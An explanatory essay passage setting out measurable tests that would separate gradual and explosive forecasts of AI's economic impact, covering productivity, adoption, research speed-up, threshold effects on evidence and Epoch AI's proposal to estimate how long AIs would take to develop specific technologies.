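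Recent measurements can better distinguish between the two main forecasts. On the gradual view, AI spreads like earlier general-purpose technologies and has effects of a similar size. On the fast view, it soon supplies so much cognitive labour that its effects exceed those of the industrial revolution. The last two columns give rough judgements of which values supporters of each view would struggle to explain.

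| | Latest reading | Gradual view expects | Fast view expects | Would count against the gradual view | Would count against the fast view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth, judged here by American output | Output grows by about 2% a year | At most 1 or 2 points more | 10% a year or more, soon after AGI | Output growth above 6% for three years running | Growth still under 3% three years after AI can do most office work |
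| Time from invention to wide use | 22% of American businesses used AI in July 2026 | Decades | A few years | People use AI in half of all working hours by the end of 2030 | Fewer than 35% of businesses use it by then |
| Pace of experimental science | No single measure; the best-known AI results of 2026 are in mathematics | Trials and laboratory work take about as long as now | Results arrive several times as fast | New drugs typically reach patients in half the usual time | AI designs most new drugs, but they fail as often and take as long to test |
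| Returns to more AI researchers | Anthropic's models improve about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 | One gain in speed, then a steady or falling pace | Each gain brings the next one sooner | The pace doubles again by the end of 2028 without faster growth in computing power | AI does nearly all AI research, yet the pace doesn't rise for two years |
| Problems with no answers to copy | New proofs in mathematics, some of which computers have checked | Success mainly where software can check the answer | Success in most fields | Experiments confirm several major theories that AI proposed | No such theory by the end of 2030 |

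Growth would have to be high to settle the dispute, because ordinary technologies can also raise it for a while. The economist Diane Coyle writes in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that broadband internet added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, taking it to around 5 per cent. Anthropic has published scenarios with growth of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 per cent a year. Only the last would be hard to mistake for the effect of a technology like broadband.

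Coyle objects that most studies examine how AI could make people more productive, and few examine what the extra productivity would be for. Cowen makes a related criticism in Hindustan Times' *Meet the world’s top AI-pilled economists*, that Acemoglu's estimate of the gains is low because it assumes AI won't do new things. If both are right, new products that people want would be an earlier sign of large effects than savings on existing tasks.

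Unemployment is a poor test of how large the effects will be. In Anthropic's fastest scenario it reaches 12 per cent, and 18 per cent among cognitive workers. Korinek and Suh's model also has very fast growth, but everyone stays in work and wages fall by about 85 per cent. The Hindustan Times article, a reprint from The Economist, noted that unemployment across rich countries was about the same in mid-2026 as when ChatGPT appeared. That is evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by now, but it is equally weak evidence against both growth forecasts.

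If the share of businesses using AI keeps growing at its recent pace, it will reach nearly half by the end of 2030, so a figure below 35 per cent would mean that adoption had slowed considerably. The fourth row of the table is harder to check, because outsiders would need to know how much computing power a company used as well as how good its models were. A single doubling, such as the one METR may have found at Anthropic, is compatible with both views.

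The speakers on Epoch's podcast also discussed economic growth of 10 per cent a year, which they expected economists to call insane. AI's success in mathematics only weakly supports a forecast like that, because Lean, the software used to check proofs, can't check whether a new factory or medicine works.

### Before and after AGI

Every test in the table could provide at least some evidence before AGI arrives, although two of the tests against the fast view need AI that already does most of the work in question. The GATE model provides another early test. Cunningham quotes its developers as saying that growth may exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks, and elsewhere that the model gives 12 per cent growth at 40 per cent automation, presumably with different settings. If AI automated 40 per cent of tasks and growth stayed near 3 per cent, that would be strong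 evidence against the model.

The speed of automation would also matter. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of bottlenecks, with k at 1, automating 40 per cent of tasks multiplies output by about 2.8. Output grows by nearly 11 per cent a year if the automation takes ten years, but by only 3.5 per cent a year if it takes thirty. If automation happened quickly, fast growth could therefore be consistent with both GATE and a model with fairly tight bottlenecks.

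Some questions can't be answered until AGI exists. These include what millions of human-level AIs would discover together, whether people would find other work once machines could do all the thinking, and whether AI research could keep speeding up with no people involved. If quality superintelligence is possible, we may only find out when a machine produces an explanation that no person can follow but whose predictions keep proving correct.

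The absence of large effects today is weak evidence on these questions if the effects begin only after a threshold. Suppose a forecaster gives explosive growth a 25 per cent chance. She is certain that no large effects will appear by 2030 if explosive growth isn't coming, and thinks this 90 per cent likely even if it is, because she expects little to happen before AGI. If none have appeared by 2030, she should lower her estimate only to 23 per cent. If she had expected large effects before AGI, and had given only a 20 per cent chance of seeing none by 2030 even if explosive growth was coming, she should lower it to 6 per cent.

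Thresholds can also make a forecast too hard to disprove. An observation can support a forecast only if its absence would have weakened that forecast. So anyone who says that nothing before AGI could count against explosive growth cannot cite OpenAI's proofs or the faster progress at Anthropic as evidence for it. People who expect a threshold should say what they expect to see before it, such as a falling cost per finished task or AI working for longer without help.

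Sceptics can protect their view in the same way, by saying after every disappointing result that AI is only a normal technology and after every impressive one that it hasn't yet spread. A model by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti makes the problem especially hard. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that the model implies output will be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. On those figures, decades of ordinary growth would be almost no evidence about whether an explosion was coming. The Asterisk essay notes that growth passes 20 per cent in the same model under other assumptions.

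Dates make a forecast easier to test. Kokotajlo expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, so if AI research is still moving at about today's pace at the end of 2028, that will be strong evidence against his forecast. It would be much weaker evidence against a forecast of AGI in 2045.

Waiting for clear results could be dangerous, however. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that concrete evidence of a threat to human survival may come too late, but they still think current estimates of that risk are too unreliable to guide governments. Observations after AGI arrives could settle who was right about its effects, but they couldn't help anyone prepare for its arrival.

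### Working out the physical steps

In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho propose a way to learn about the period after AGI before it arrives. They quote Cotra, who expects that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. They find it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had taken over AI research. But the rest of the argument assumes that the main obstacle to such technologies is a shortage of skilled workers, and hardly anyone has worked out how hard they are to build.

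Denain and Ho suggest three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define exactly what it has to do.
2. Make explicit assumptions about AI, for example that each AI can replace a remote worker and needs one H100 chip.
3. Estimate how long these AIs would need to develop the technology, or what resources they would use.

They know of only one public example, by Damon Binder. He designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would be about 8,000 times as large after a year. An engineer who doubts that result can look for the slowest step, such as mining, refining or transport, without having an opinion about superintelligence.

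Calculations like this have sometimes worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid-fuel rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before the first one reached space. Arthur C. Clarke proposed a network of communications satellites about 19 years before it became practical. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successful cases, and counting the failures might make the method look much less reliable.

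Nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligence would do, but Denain and Ho think we could start by considering what a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could do. If they could develop nanotechnology in a few years, a billion cleverer AIs could too. If they couldn't, the prediction that a superintelligence would develop it that quickly depends on abilities beyond ours, and people could argue about which ones.

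Denain and Ho also warn against judging everything by economic output. Even if we knew that output would grow a hundredfold, we wouldn't know whether AIs could build biological weapons or whether people could upload their brains.

An estimate of how long one technology would take to develop could also show what to watch before AGI. Suppose a plan for nanotechnology needed a thousand week-long experiments, done one after another. They would take about 19 years however fast the AIs thought. If laboratories found a way to do each experiment in an hour, all of them would take about six weeks, and we could observe that improvement long before anyone built an AGI.
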